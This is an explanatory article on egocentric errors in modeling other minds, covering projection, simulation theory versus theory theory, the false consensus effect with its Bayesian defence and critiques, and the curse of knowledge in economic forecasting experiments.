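# Egocentric errors in modeling minds unlike one's own

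## Modeling other minds by starting from one's own

People can closely inspect only their own minds, so they naturally use them as a guide to what others think, feel or will choose. Psychologists call this projection, which means treating one's own beliefs, knowledge, feelings or choices as evidence about those of a target, the person, animal or machine whose mind is being predicted. Projection is often sensible, because people are alike in many ways. It becomes an egocentric error when the predictor gives it more weight than the likeness justifies. Philosophers identified the underlying problem long before experimenters began measuring forms of the error in the 1970s. These forms include the false consensus effect (people who make a choice think it more common than people who make the opposite choice do) and the curse of knowledge (people who know something struggle to predict the thinking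 of people who don't).

The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed an evolutionary purpose for projection. In *The social function of intellect* (1976), he argued that the higher intellectual faculties of primates evolved to cope with the complexities of social life. Over the next decade, notably in the books *Consciousness Regained* (1983) and *The Inner Eye* (1986), he extended the idea to introspection. He wrote in New Scientist (1982) that an internal nervous mechanism controls human behaviour, working partly on its own to collate information and make plans, and that consciousness gives people an explanatory model of this mechanism in themselves. On this view, introspection is an inner eye that helps people understand others. Someone who has noticed how jealousy affects her own conduct can recognise it in a neighbour. Humphrey (1987) described early humans as "natural psychologists"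 who used reflexive consciousness to build working models of their own and other people's minds.

Humphrey's theory assumes that people probably have broadly similar motives, feelings and intentions because they belong to one species, as a reviewer noted in The Spectator (1983). Where minds are not similar, people can learn only about their own through introspection. The theory is also speculative as an account of human evolution. Humphrey opened *The uses of consciousness* (1987), a lecture at the American Museum of Natural History, by telling his audience that he had no new research findings to report. Years later, he stood by the claim that humans have a special capacity for mind-reading, though he wanted to "pull back a bit".

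John Stuart Mill had used the same pattern of inference in 1865 to answer a more basic question, how anyone knows that other people have minds at all. In his own case he found a regular sequence in which something happens to the body, a feeling follows, and the feeling produces outward behaviour. In other people he could observe only the first and last steps, with the same regularity between them. He concluded that a feeling must occur between them there too, and he compared this reasoning to Newton's inference that the same force holds the planets in orbit and brings down an apple. Philosophers call Mill's inference the argument from analogy.

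The standard objection to inferring other people's mental states from one's own is that it generalises from a single case. Encyclopedia.com's *Other Minds* gives the example of a person who groans because her decayed tooth hurts, sees a neighbour groaning over a decayed tooth, and infers that he is in pain. The inference would be fairly strong if she had confirmed the link between decay, pain and groaning in a large and varied set of people, but she has confirmed it only in herself.

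The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* gives the defenders' main answers. A. J. Ayer held that the sample is larger than it looks, since each of us has observed our own mental states alongside our own behaviour many times and in many settings. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson thought one case was enough if it establishes a link between mental states and behaviour. Hyslop later rested the argument on the principle that like causes have like effects. If my brain states cause my feelings, similar brain states in others should cause similar feelings. Bryan Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, goes further and argues that reasoning by analogy can be uniquely suited to single instances.

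These replies give better grounds for believing that other minds exist than for particular claims about their contents. The philosopher Anita Avramides separates a "thick" doubt about whether anyone else has a mind from the "thin" everyday doubt about what somebody is thinking or feeling. Ayer's countless self-observations help less with the thin doubt than they seem to, because they show how one mind varies from situation to situation. Predicting what someone else thinks or feels also requires knowing how minds vary from person to person, which no amount of self-observation can reveal.

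A rival justification for believing in other minds treats other people's mental states as physicists treat electrons, as unobservable things that best explain what we observe, so it doesn't generalize from one's own case. Robert Pargetter defended this view in 1984, and one attraction is that it can support belief in minds quite unlike one's own, including those of other species. Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that observable behaviour is too little evidence unless one adds what one knows from one's own case.

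### How a simulation runs and where it breaks

Psychologists and philosophers of mind have a parallel disagreement about how people actually predict each other. Its current form dates from 1986, when the philosophers Jane Heal and Robert Gordon each published a paper proposing that we understand others by simulating them. On the older account, the "theory theory", people predict others by applying beliefs about how minds work, drawn from observation, inference and instruction. Simulation theorists think a person can often do without these beliefs and use her own mind as a working model of the other mind.

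The cognitive neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, illustrates the contrast between using a theory of other minds and simulating them with a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above a pool. To predict where an inner tube will land, you could apply a theory of motion, or you could slide a miniature tube down a scale model and look, without knowing any physics. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, considered these the only two plausible accounts and thought they excluded each other, so they counted evidence against one as evidence for the other.

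A host making a chilli stew might wonder whether her guest will like it. If she reasons by theory, she recalls that he grew up on mild food and that people who did tend to dislike hot dishes, and concludes that he will probably dislike this one. If she simulates, she imagines being in his situation, arriving at eight, hungry and with no idea what is in the pot. She then lets her own appetite and taste respond to that imagined situation, roughly as they would to a real bowl. If her reaction is pleasure at the first spoonful, she attributes that pleasure to him, without needing any view about how taste works.

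The host's own states can enter her simulation of the guest at the start. She isn't hungry, because she has been tasting from the pot since four o'clock, and she knows how many peppers went in, but neither fact belongs in a simulation of him. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who did much to develop simulation theory, calls keeping such things out "quarantine" and failing to do so "quarantine failure". If she fails to quarantine her fullness, she will predict that he has little appetite and cook too small a portion. If she fails to quarantine her knowledge of the peppers, she will expect him to be cautious with the first spoonful, though he has no reason to be. On this account, the curse of knowledge is a quarantine failure involving knowledge.

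Leakage can also happen in the other direction, when someone else's perspective intrudes on one's own judgments. Psychologists call this altercentric bias. The essay *Under Influence* raises the possibility that confusing self and other in this way would have been an evolutionary disadvantage, and so questions whether simulation could plausibly have evolved. This also casts some doubt on Humphrey's account.

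Suppose instead that the quarantine holds and the host imagines his evening perfectly. She can still get the wrong answer, because she responds to the imagined stew with her own palate, and the amount of chilli she finds pleasant gives him pain. More careful imagining won't help, since the inputs were right and the process was wrong for this target. Information about him would help, such as a memory of him abandoning a curry. But to use it, she has to overrule or correct her own reaction, which means reasoning with at least a small theory of how he differs from her.

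Simulating another mind can also produce a state that the other mind does not have in any form. Suppose the guest lost his sense of smell years ago. When the host imagines him coming through the door, she feels a rush of comfort at the smell of cumin. Her error about the chilli was one of degree, so she could in principle adjust her estimate until it was right. But he doesn't smell the cumin at all, so she has to stop asking how much he enjoys it. Such gaps are usually narrow between people and wider between people and animals, and some animals may also have states that no human simulation could produce.

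In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James warned his colleagues against an egocentric error he called the "psychologist's fallacy", the observer's "confusion of his own standpoint with that of the mental fact" he is reporting on. A psychologist studying somebody's thought of an object also knows the object himself, and easily supposes that the thought presents it as he knows it. In the same way, a host who spent an afternoon making a stew and knows how many peppers are in it may assume that her guest, who sees only a bowl of something red, thinks of it as she does. James described another variety of the fallacy, which is to assume that a mental state is conscious of itself in the way the psychologist is conscious of it.

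He was even more pessimistic about the study of animals, infants and people of distant cultures, where he thought the investigator's personal bias went largely unchecked. One of his examples was an observer who decides that a child lacks self-consciousness because the child refers to himself in the third person. The observer denies that the child has this state because the child doesn't show the outward sign that would accompany it in an adult like the observer. So using oneself as the standard can lead to errors about which states others lack as well as which they have.

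### The argument from error

Saxe's 2005 article attacked a strong form of simulation theory that had become popular with neuroscientists. The theory drew on mirror neurons, cells in the premotor cortex of macaques that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees or hears the same action. Its proponents proposed that the brain understands others by resonating with them, without using a theory of how minds work. Saxe responded by looking at the mistakes people make and asking which mechanism would produce them, an approach she credits to Stich and Nichols.

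In her waterslide example, many people draw a curve when asked for the tube's path after it leaves the spiral, as though the tube had kept some of the slide's bend. Almost nobody draws a path bending the opposite way. The mistakes go in one direction because they come from a specific false belief about motion. Someone using a scale model would also make mistakes, by releasing the tube carelessly or misreading the landing point, but those would scatter evenly around the truth.

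Saxe then looks for mistakes about minds that consistently go in one direction. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of two dishes, a round one holding red and green beads and a square one holding only yellow beads. Both watched as a bead from the round dish was moved, under cover, into an opaque bag. Only the child knew that it was green. Asked what colour the adult thought it was, the four-year-olds overwhelmingly answered red, and none answered yellow. A child simulating the adult should say that the adult doesn't know, or, if the child's own knowledge influenced the answer, that the adult thinks it's green. Saxe attributes the answer "red" to a false rule in the child's developing theory of mind, that a person who is ignorant must also be wrong.

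Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and then how their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected an even stronger bias. Kruger and Gilovich called this naive cynicism. Saxe also notes that two-year-olds can reason about desires that differ from their own, but they can't do the same with beliefs for at least another year, although they have had both desires and beliefs all along. If having a state were enough to simulate it in others, the two abilities should appear together.

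Goldman and the psychologist Natalie Sebanz replied in the same journal later that year. They argued partly that Saxe had defined her target too narrowly. Mirroring is one kind of simulation, and as Goldman argues in *Mirroring, Mindreading, and Simulation*, simulation also covers more deliberate mindreading that does not depend on it. The host in her kitchen isn't mirroring anyone, since her guest hasn't arrived yet. Her kind of simulation takes inputs, and those inputs can be wrong. Goldman and Sebanz also made their own argument from error. Many of the mistakes people make about others are biased toward the predictor's own knowledge, feelings and preferences. A theory of minds as such would not produce that bias, whereas a simulator who imperfectly quarantined their own mental states would show it constantly.

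Saxe had already accepted that simulation theory easily explains the curse of knowledge as a case of bad inputs. She objected that bad inputs do not explain the beads result without an explanation of why the inputs go wrong in just that way, and the reply does not include one.

Her waterslide analogy is weaker than it looks, however, because a scale model gives scattered errors only if it is faithful. If the miniature slide is a few degrees too steep, every tube will miss on the same side. One person's mind is very often an unfaithful model of another's in the same way. One-sided errors therefore fit either account, but their direction is informative. Ruffman's children knew the bead was green but answered red, and the spouses were even-handed themselves but predicted selfishness. In both cases people's answers erred away from their own state, which simulation can't easily explain. In the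 false consensus effect and the curse of knowledge, they err toward it.

Even errors toward the self do not rule out a naive theory, since a predictor who knows little about the target may fill in her own beliefs as a default. Saxe's proposed hybrid model allows for this by having a naive theory set up the simulation and determine which adjustments to make from defaults such as the observer's own beliefs. The model can account for all the errors, but it loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive, because the predictor now needs a theory of the target before she can start imagining him. In 2003, Nichols and Stich had instead attributed the predictions people get right to simulation and most of those they get wrong to other processes. Saxe rejected this on the grounds that a naive theory is also right most of the time, which is why people keep it.

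Saxe (2009) continued the dispute in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is*, using the case of a man who stops at the gym on a Monday morning, finds it closed and only then remembers that it's a national holiday. Although realising this may feel like something, having forgotten it felt like nothing, even to him, so an inner eye of Humphrey's kind would have had nothing to see. Yet anyone who hears the story easily attributes the forgetting to him. A simulation theorist can answer that the host's method works on beliefs as well as sensations and doesn't need each state to have a feel, but she must still explain how the host knows which belief to remove from the imagined man's head. By 2009 many researchers had settled on some mixture of the two accounts.

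## Overestimating how many people choose as we do

The false consensus effect is an egocentric error that both simulation theorists and their critics have to explain. Ross, Greene and House (1977) named it in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In four studies, they asked Stanford undergraduates to choose between two courses of action, or to place themselves in one of two categories, and to estimate what percentage of other students would fall on each side. Students on a given side nearly always gave a higher estimate for that side than students on the other side did.

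Ross and colleagues used "false consensus effect" to mean that people who make a choice think it more common than people who don't. The effect is often described more loosely as a tendency to overestimate how many others agree with us, and *False Consensus Effect*, a teaching chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines it that way. Under the narrower definition, people can show the effect without overestimating. A man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that hardly anyone else would, and he may even underestimate the number, but he shows the effect if his estimate is higher than other people's. Similarly, abusive and non-abusive parents might all underestimate how common child abuse is, and the effect would still be present if the abusive parents gave the higher estimate.

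### The four studies

In the first study, 320 undergraduates each read one of four short stories ending in a choice. In one, a shopper praises a supermarket to a stranger, who turns out to have filmed the conversation and wants a signed release to use it in a commercial. In another, a driver caught at 38 miles per hour in a 25 zone can pay a $20 fine or contest the summons, which has the weather, time and location wrong. The other two concerned a vote between individual and group term papers, and a referendum on the space program. The students estimated how their peers would choose before giving their own choice. Those who would sign the supermarket's release estimated that 75.6% of their peers would sign, while those who would refuse estimated 57.3%. Averaged over the four stories, the gap was about 17 percentage points.

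The term-paper story shows why the exact definition of the false consensus effect matters. Four in five readers preferred to write their own paper, but they guessed that only 67% of their peers would, 13 points too low. Those who preferred group papers guessed that 46% would choose to write alone. The false consensus effect is the 21-point difference between these two guesses, and it exists even though most readers underestimated how many people agreed with them.

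In the second study, 80 students answered questions about themselves and estimated how "college students in general" would answer. On 32 of the 34 usable items, as predicted, students who gave an answer thought it was more common than students who answered differently did. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63% of students agreed, while those who did not expect it estimated 35%. Students who ate brown bread estimated that 53% of students did, while those who ate white bread estimated that 37% ate brown. But only 17 of the differences reached even a lenient level of significance, and questions about everyday activities such as playing tennis or giving blood produced no reliable effect.

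The other two studies used a sandwich board. In the hypothetical version, 104 students read about an experimenter who asks a volunteer to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a board that reads "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to record the remarks of passers-by. In the real version, an experimenter asked 80 students in person to do this. They knew they would get their course credit whether or not they agreed, and they marked their decision privately before estimating what others would do.

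| Version and sign | Agreed to wear it | Agreers' estimate of how many would agree | Refusers' estimate of how many would agree | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, "Eat at Joe's" | 27 of 51 | 64.6% | 31.2% | 33.4 |
| Hypothetical, "Repent" | 27 of 53 | 58.3% | 29.7% | 28.6 |
| Hypothetical, both signs | 54 of 104 | 61.4% | 30.4% | 31.0 |
| Real, "Eat at Joe's" | 28 of 40 | 60.8% | 43.3% | 17.5 |
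| Real, "Repent" | 20 of 40 | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40.2 |
| Real, both signs | 48 of 80 | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 |

Overall, 60% of the students who faced the real request agreed to it. Those who agreed had estimated that 62% would, which was almost exactly right, while those who refused had estimated 33%, which was far too low. With the "Eat at Joe's" sign, the students who agreed underestimated how many others would, guessing 61% when the actual figure was 70%.

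Ross and colleagues also asked the students to judge the personalities of a person who agreed to wear the sign and a person who refused, and measured how far the ratings on eight traits departed from "average". In the hypothetical version, students who would refuse rated the wearer a total of 170 points from average and the fellow refuser only 109. Students who would wear the sign rated both about 133 points from average. Refusers therefore thought wearing the sign revealed more about a person than refusing did, while wearers thought the two choices about equally revealing. The same pattern appeared, somewhat weaker, when students judged two supposedly real participants whose likes and dislikes they had read.

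### Why people might do it, and how reliably they do

Ross and colleagues considered several causes. People mostly know others like themselves, so the acquaintances they think of are a skewed sample. Their own choice also comes to mind more easily than the alternative. Finally, they have to fill in details that the question leaves open. A student who imagines jeering classmates will refuse to wear the sandwich board and expect others to refuse, while one who imagines a disappointed experimenter will agree and expect others to agree. These students differ more in how they picture the situation than in how they view other people.

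Experimental evidence supports this last explanation. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* describes an experiment in which some people answered a general version of a question and others a specific version. The general version, which left more room for interpretation, produced the larger effect. People whom the experimenters led to interpret the alternatives in the same way also tended to make the same choices.

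In 1985 Brian Mullen and six colleagues pooled 115 tests of the effect from 23 studies. Zubrod and colleagues report that the combined result was highly significant and moderate in size. The effect was larger when people judged few items and when they estimated consensus before stating their own choice. The finding about order counts against one motivational explanation, that people exaggerate support for a choice they have already made in order to look normal. If that were the cause, the effect would be larger when people stated their choice first.

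More recent work has mostly extended the finding to new groups rather than repeating the original procedures. Zubrod and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bunker and Varnum in which heavier social media users showed a stronger effect, though the difference was smaller than laypeople expected. They also cite a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira in which lobbyists, journalists and other unelected American political elites believed the public shared their views.

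Offering money for accuracy does not seem to eliminate the effect either. Mullen analysed an old television game show, *Play the Percentages*, in which contestants guessed what share of the studio audience could answer a trivia question. According to Brett Pelham's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, contestants who knew an answer consistently overestimated how many of the audience knew it too, although accurate guesses could win them thousands of dollars. The overestimate was largest when few others knew the answer. Pelham also describes a student sample in which 30% believed that aliens with technology exist, and those believers thought that about 60% of their peers agreed.

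### One's own choice as a sample of one

These studies establish that people's estimates lean toward their own choices, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that this lean need not be a mistake. The more common a behaviour is, the more likely any given person is to show it, so a person who shows it is evidence that it is common. Dawes (1999) complained that even some professional psychologists fail to see that one observation can tell us something about a base rate, and that they call the inference a false consensus effect when the observation is about oneself.

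The mathematics is due to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who worked out in the eighteenth century how to estimate an unknown proportion from a few observations. Suppose a student has no idea what share of her peers, *p*, would wear the sign, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her. She then discovers that she would wear it herself. That discovery was twice as likely if *p* is 0.8 as if it is 0.4, and impossible if *p* is 0, so each value of *p* gains or loses credibility in proportion to its size. Her new probability density is 2*p* (the 2 makes the total come to 1), and her best estimate is its average:

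∫₀¹ *p* · 2*p* d*p* = 2/3

If she finds that she would refuse, the density is 2(1 − *p*) and the average is 1/3. In general, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* observations with *s* successes. With one observation, this is 2/3 for a yes and 1/3 for a no.

Two students who choose differently and know only their own answers should therefore give estimates 33 points apart. In the sandwich-board studies, the gap was 29 points for the real request and 31 for the hypothetical one, with estimates close to 2/3 and 1/3. The four stories in the first study produced a gap of only 17 points. By this standard, neither set of participants projected too much, and if anything the story readers projected too little. Because students who choose differently have different evidence, at least one group will be wrong about the true percentage even if everyone reasons perfectly.

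The same arithmetic explains why people in a minority look so biased. If 30% of people have a trait, someone who has it and estimates that 67% of people do is 37 points too high. Someone who lacks it and estimates that 67% of people also lack it is 3 points too low, because the true figure is 70%. Both reasoned the same way, but the person with the unusual trait had a misleading sample. Pelham's believers in aliens estimated 60%, which is if anything a little more cautious than the 67% given by Laplace's rule.

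However, the 33-point benchmark holds only for someone who knows nothing about her peers' choices. If a student has already seen how *n* peers chose, her own choice is one observation among *n* + 1, and under Laplace's rule her estimate should be 1/(*n* + 3) higher if she chose yes than if she chose no. The difference is 25 points after seeing one other person, 17 after three, and about 4 after twenty. The 17-point gap in the stories would therefore be right for readers whose knowledge of their peers was equivalent to about three observations. Students who have lived on a campus for a year presumably know more than that about their classmates' attitude to term papers, though perhaps not about their attitude to sandwich boards.

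A gap larger than 33 points can also be reasonable. Someone who expects people to be nearly unanimous on a question, without knowing which way, should let her own answer move her estimate a good deal further. The 40-point gap for the "Repent" sign might be reasonable for people with that expectation, although it came from only 20 students on each side. One can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether people are reasoning badly, because the right size depends on what they knew beforehand.

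Vanberg (2019) proves a broader version of the point in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*. If the traits that drive behaviour come from a common distribution that nobody knows, rational people's beliefs about others, and about others' beliefs, will correlate with their own behaviour. Economists therefore can't take such a correlation as evidence that the beliefs caused the behaviour.

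Accuracy is a better test of whether people project too much. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, pointed out that some people would have predicted others better had they projected more. This challenged the usual assumption that relying on our own attitudes makes those predictions worse. A person who ignores her own reaction discards evidence, and the loss can be large if she has little else to go on.

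### Projecting too much

The most direct reply to Dawes was Krueger and Clement's *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994). They accepted that some projection is justified. To measure the excess, they had each person estimate how many others would endorse each of many items, then checked whether her errors leaned toward her own answers. Someone who gives her own answers the right weight will still make errors, but she should overestimate support about as often for items she rejects as for items she endorses. If she tends to overestimate support for what she endorses and underestimate it for what she rejects, she is projecting too much.

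They illustrate this with four actors. Actors A and B each appeal to 70% of filmgoers, and C and D to 30%. If tastes for the four are independent, a filmgoer's preferences have a 65% chance of correlating positively with the actors' popularity and an 8% chance of correlating negatively, so her own taste is a sensible guide. Suppose she likes A, B and C. If she estimates 80% for each of them and 20% for D, her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10, and they correlate 0.66 with her preferences. If she estimates 60% for each and 40% for D, her errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation is −0.17. In both cases she ranks the actors the same way and uses only her own taste, but she generalizes from it too much in the first case and too little in the second. Krueger and Clement call a positive correlation between errors and preferences the truly false consensus effect.

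In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, 122 Brown undergraduates read 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry" and "I have very few headaches". They said whether they agreed with each, and later estimated what percentage of adults would agree. The researchers compared these estimates with the percentages in the inventory's manual. One group read an explanation of the bias and was asked to be as accurate as possible. Another saw the true percentage after every estimate, a third got both, and a fourth got neither.

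On all 40 statements, students who agreed gave higher estimates than students who disagreed, and 19 of the differences were individually significant. The average truly false consensus correlation was 0.16. It was 0.12 for students who got no help, 0.15 for those who read the explanation, 0.16 for those who got feedback, and 0.22 for those who got both. These differences were not reliable, but they give no sign that the help worked. Feedback did reduce the average size of the errors, from about 22 points to about 19, because students learned to make less extreme guesses. However, the true percentage for one statement carried no information about the next.

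The same data support Hoch. When Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of students' own answers, the correlation between estimated and actual percentages fell from 0.07 to almost zero, so what little accuracy the students had came from projecting. But their own answers correlated 0.35 with their estimates and only 0.18 with the truth, which means they relied on their own answers about twice as heavily as the evidence warranted. They also didn't know which of them were typical. Students with unusual answers projected just as much as students with common ones, and consequently showed the bias most strongly.

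The students were estimating the views of American adults, which complicates the 0.18 because Brown undergraduates are not a random sample of that population. The manual gave 47% agreement with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", while 61% of the students in the second experiment agreed. So some of what Krueger and Clement measured may be the students' failure to realise how much they differ from the general population. That is still an error of projection, but it differs from misjudging how much evidence one random observation provides.

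### Adding other people's choices

If people reason as Dawes suggested, learning what somebody else chose should change their estimates as much as their own choice did. Krueger and Clement tested this with the statement about scolding. Ninety-seven students answered and gave an estimate. They then saw the answer of another person, supposedly drawn at random from a database, and guessed that person's estimate. Finally, they gave their own estimate again.

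Students expected the other person to show the false consensus effect almost exactly as strongly as they did themselves. They expected an estimate of 66% from someone who agreed with the statement and 48% from someone who didn't. But this insight barely affected their own final estimates, which shifted by 21 points depending on their own answer and by less than 10 depending on the other person's. Students who agreed when the other person disagreed had the same evidence as students who disagreed when the other person agreed, one yes and one no. Their estimates should have been about the same, but they were 59% and 47%.

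In the third experiment, Krueger and Clement described the Stanford sandwich-board study to 222 students, asked whether they would have worn the sign, and asked them to estimate what percentage of the Stanford students had agreed. The students then imagined meeting first one participant, then three, then twenty, all of whom had agreed to wear it. A separate group of 97 students estimated the proportion of blue chips in an urn after drawing one, three and twenty blue chips. Laplace's rule gives the same answers for both tasks, rising from 50% with no evidence to 67%, 80% and 95%.

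Three quarters of the students with the urn left their estimate at 50% after drawing one blue chip, though the first chip should have moved them more than any other. After twenty, they reached 84%. People thus make too little of a single chip but a great deal of their own single choice. Before hearing about anybody else, students who would wear the sign gave estimates about 20 points higher than students who would refuse. After hearing of twenty people who all chose to wear it, the two groups were still 15 points apart, at 67% and 52%, when their own choice should by then have made a difference of 4 or 5 points. If the 52% estimate were correct, the chance of meeting twenty wearers in a row would be about two in a million.

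Krueger and Clement thought these results ruled out statistical reasoning, and proposed instead a fast, more or less automatic association between oneself and the norm. They acknowledged that most studies of the effect, including their own, are correlational, and that people may make a choice because they think it is popular. In the third experiment, 43% of students said they would wear the sign when asked after reading about the twenty wearers, compared with 31% when asked before. That difference falls just short of significance, so conformity may play some part. But conformity can't explain a 1985 study by McCauley and colleagues, in which patients whose kidney transplants had succeeded gave higher estimates of the success rate than patients whose transplants had failed or who were still waiting for one, because believing that most transplants succeed doesn't make one's own succeed.

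Economists objected to the way psychologists ran these experiments. The answers were often hypothetical, the other people were sometimes fictitious, and nobody was paid for being right. Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, paid for accurate estimates and used real choices, such as whether to take one's fee today or wait a month for 10% more. In each session 16 people chose, and in half of the rounds they saw the choices of four randomly selected others before estimating those of the remaining eleven. They used their own choice as evidence, but in all five sessions they gave it less weight than one other person's choice, the opposite of Krueger and Clement's finding.

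Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, then brought the effect back. They put 128 University of Bonn students into groups of four and gave each student 10 euros. Each student could call for a lottery, which took 2 euros from every group member and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. Each student then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other three groups had called for a lottery, and received 15 euros for an exactly correct estimate.

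One set of students learned how many lotteries their group had called for. Another set learned only their own payoff, which contained the same information because each lottery cost everyone 2 euros and any winnings were multiples of 10 euros. A payoff ending in 8 meant one lottery, 6 meant two, 4 meant three and 2 meant four. Either way, all four members of a group could work from the same four choices, so their estimates should not have depended on which choice was their own. If there were a false consensus effect, those who had called for a lottery would give higher estimates than the others in their group.

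When students saw the number directly, they showed no false consensus effect. Of the nine groups whose members had chosen differently, seven showed the opposite pattern, one was tied and only one showed the effect. When students had to work the number out from their payoff, all ten mixed groups showed the effect, and in six of them the difference was more than 3 people out of 12. Other students gave one estimate before learning anything and another afterwards. Their first estimates leaned clearly toward their own choices but their second did not, so they weren't sticking to what they had already said.

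Engelmann and Strobel concluded that the effect comes from a failure to process information rather than from egocentrism. Most of the students who had to decode the payoff seem never to have thought of doing so, rather than trying and getting it wrong. As a group, they spent 59 seconds on the estimate, compared with 77 seconds for students who had the number in front of them, and nearly all of those who mentioned using the number had worked it out correctly. The published version, *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly* (2012), has the same conclusion.

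The two explanations can be combined. A failure to look for information can explain why the Bonn students neglected their payoff, but not why they fell back on their own choice, which egocentrism explains. Krueger and Clement's results remain hard to reconcile with either explanation, because their students could also see other people's choices. However, those students had no money at stake, and they may not have believed that twenty strangers had all agreed to wear a sandwich board.

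Better use of the evidence did not make the Bonn students more accurate, either. Ten of the 48 who saw only their payoff guessed the number exactly, compared with six of the 48 who saw three other people's choices. Three people are a small sample, and Engelmann and Strobel suspected that the students who saw these choices relied on them too much.

Outside the laboratory, people have plenty of information about others, but it doesn't come as a list. Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, asked 154 students at the University of Warwick about their height, weight, happiness, politics and brand of phone, and about how common these were among other Warwick students. Students earned a £5 bonus if one randomly chosen answer was within 10% of the truth. Tall students gave higher estimates of other students' heights than short students did, although they had all been looking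 at the same student body. Proto and Sgroi take this as evidence against Engelmann and Strobel's first conclusion, but it fits Engelmann and Strobel's second experiment well, since students have to gather and remember other people's heights to use them.

One of Proto and Sgroi's measures is weaker than it looks. They asked students what percentage of others were shorter than they were, and found that students at the extremes overestimated how many were like them, while those near the middle were about right. Guessing would produce much the same pattern, since a student taller than 98% of the others has far more room to guess too low than too high. Their questions about average height and weight don't have this problem.

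Proto and Sgroi suggest that people learn mostly from friends who resemble them and then treat those friends as independent observations. Ten friends who chose each other for their politics provide much less evidence about a country than ten strangers do, and someone who gives both groups equal weight will be too confident that the country agrees with her.

Projection is an error when a person's own choice shifts her estimate of a group's choices more than a random member's choice would, given everything else she knows. This can happen because she ignores other evidence or because she isn't a random member of the group. People seem to have some sense of the second problem. In a 1993 study by Krueger and Zeiger, students projected too much onto the general population and their own sex, but not onto the opposite sex.

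## Failing to set aside what we know

The students in the sandwich-board study could not know how their classmates would choose, so it was reasonable for them to treat their own choice as a clue. The curse of knowledge has no such justification. The predictor knows that the target lacks a piece of information, but her prediction is still biased toward it. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's story of an eminent biologist who lost his lay audience without noticing. He presumably knew that his listeners had not studied biology, but he seemed surprised and rather annoyed when the host interrupted and asked him to explain his work more clearly.

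Suppose a woman has peeked at the last page of a detective novel and is guessing whom her friend, who is halfway through, suspects. She has read every chapter he has, so she already has what she needs to work out his suspicions. Knowing who did it gives her no further information about him, so her projection weight, *w* (how strongly a prediction about someone else depends on the predictor's own state), should be zero.

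The curse of knowledge also seems to run in only one direction, at least in children. In *Children Are Cursed* (2003), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found that three- to five-year-olds misjudged what another person knew when they themselves knew more, but not when they knew less. The false consensus effect runs in both directions, since students who refused to wear the sandwich board expected others to refuse, just as those who agreed expected others to agree.

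### Predicting other people's forecasts

Economists usually assume that a well-informed person can work out what a less informed person will think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested that assumption with money at stake. They start from a theorem of probability, the law of iterated expectations. If one forecaster knows everything that another knows and more, her best forecast of the other's forecast is simply the forecast she would make without the extra information. They then allow for a bias:

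E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = *w* · E(X | I₁) + (1 − *w*) · E(X | I₀)

Here X is the quantity to forecast, I₀ is the less informed person's information, and I₁ is that information plus more. The left side is the informed person's guess about the less informed person's forecast. If *w* is 0, the informed person ignores her extra information, as she should, and if *w* is 1, she acts as though everybody had it.

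Fifty-one students at the Wharton business school read a financial report on each of eight real but little-known companies. Each report gave earnings per share up to 1979 and described the company's prospects. The students forecast each company's 1980 earnings and earned a dollar for every forecast within 10% of the actual figure. Other students later saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included, and estimated the average forecast of the students who had not seen them.

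The researchers knew both the uninformed forecast and the true earnings, so they could calculate *w* by dividing the difference between an informed student's guess and the uninformed forecast by the difference between the true earnings and that forecast. Diamond Shamrock, for example, earned $3.66 a share in 1980. If the uninformed students had forecast $3.40 on average and an informed student guessed that they had forecast $3.53, her *w* would be 0.13/0.26, or one half.

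The same company shows how the extra figure could mislead someone. Its report said that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents and would have a smaller effect in 1980. A student who knows that earnings rose from $3.37 in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980 may think any sensible reader would have added the 30 cents back. But Camerer and colleagues point out that the remark about the acquisition stands out only because it explains the rise. To a student without the 1980 figure, it is one detail among many.

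Thirty-two MBA students at the University of Chicago made their estimates alone, earning a dollar for each estimate within 10% of the uninformed average. Thirteen of them learned that average after every guess. Both groups' estimates leaned toward the true earnings, and the feedback made no difference. Another 31 Chicago students, who did not know the true earnings, estimated the same average. Their guesses scattered evenly around it, so the task itself does not produce the bias.

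Camerer and colleagues then tested whether a market would correct the error. Two groups of nine Wharton students, who knew the true 1980 earnings, traded assets that paid a dividend equal to the uninformed average forecast. Traders who overestimated that average would pay too much for the asset, and anyone who noticed could profit by selling to them. For each company, the students traded by calling out bids and offers in two four-minute periods, and privately estimated the uninformed average before, between and after the periods.

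Prices settled between the uninformed forecast and the true earnings. The traders' final estimates were about half as biased as those of the students who worked alone, but the reduction was statistically reliable for only three of the eight companies, and for two the traders were slightly more biased. The comparison is imperfect because the traders were Wharton students with experience of market experiments, while those working alone were Chicago MBA students. Still, the trading itself seems to have helped. Of the 131 trader estimates that clearly moved toward or away from the uninformed forecast, 83 moved toward it.

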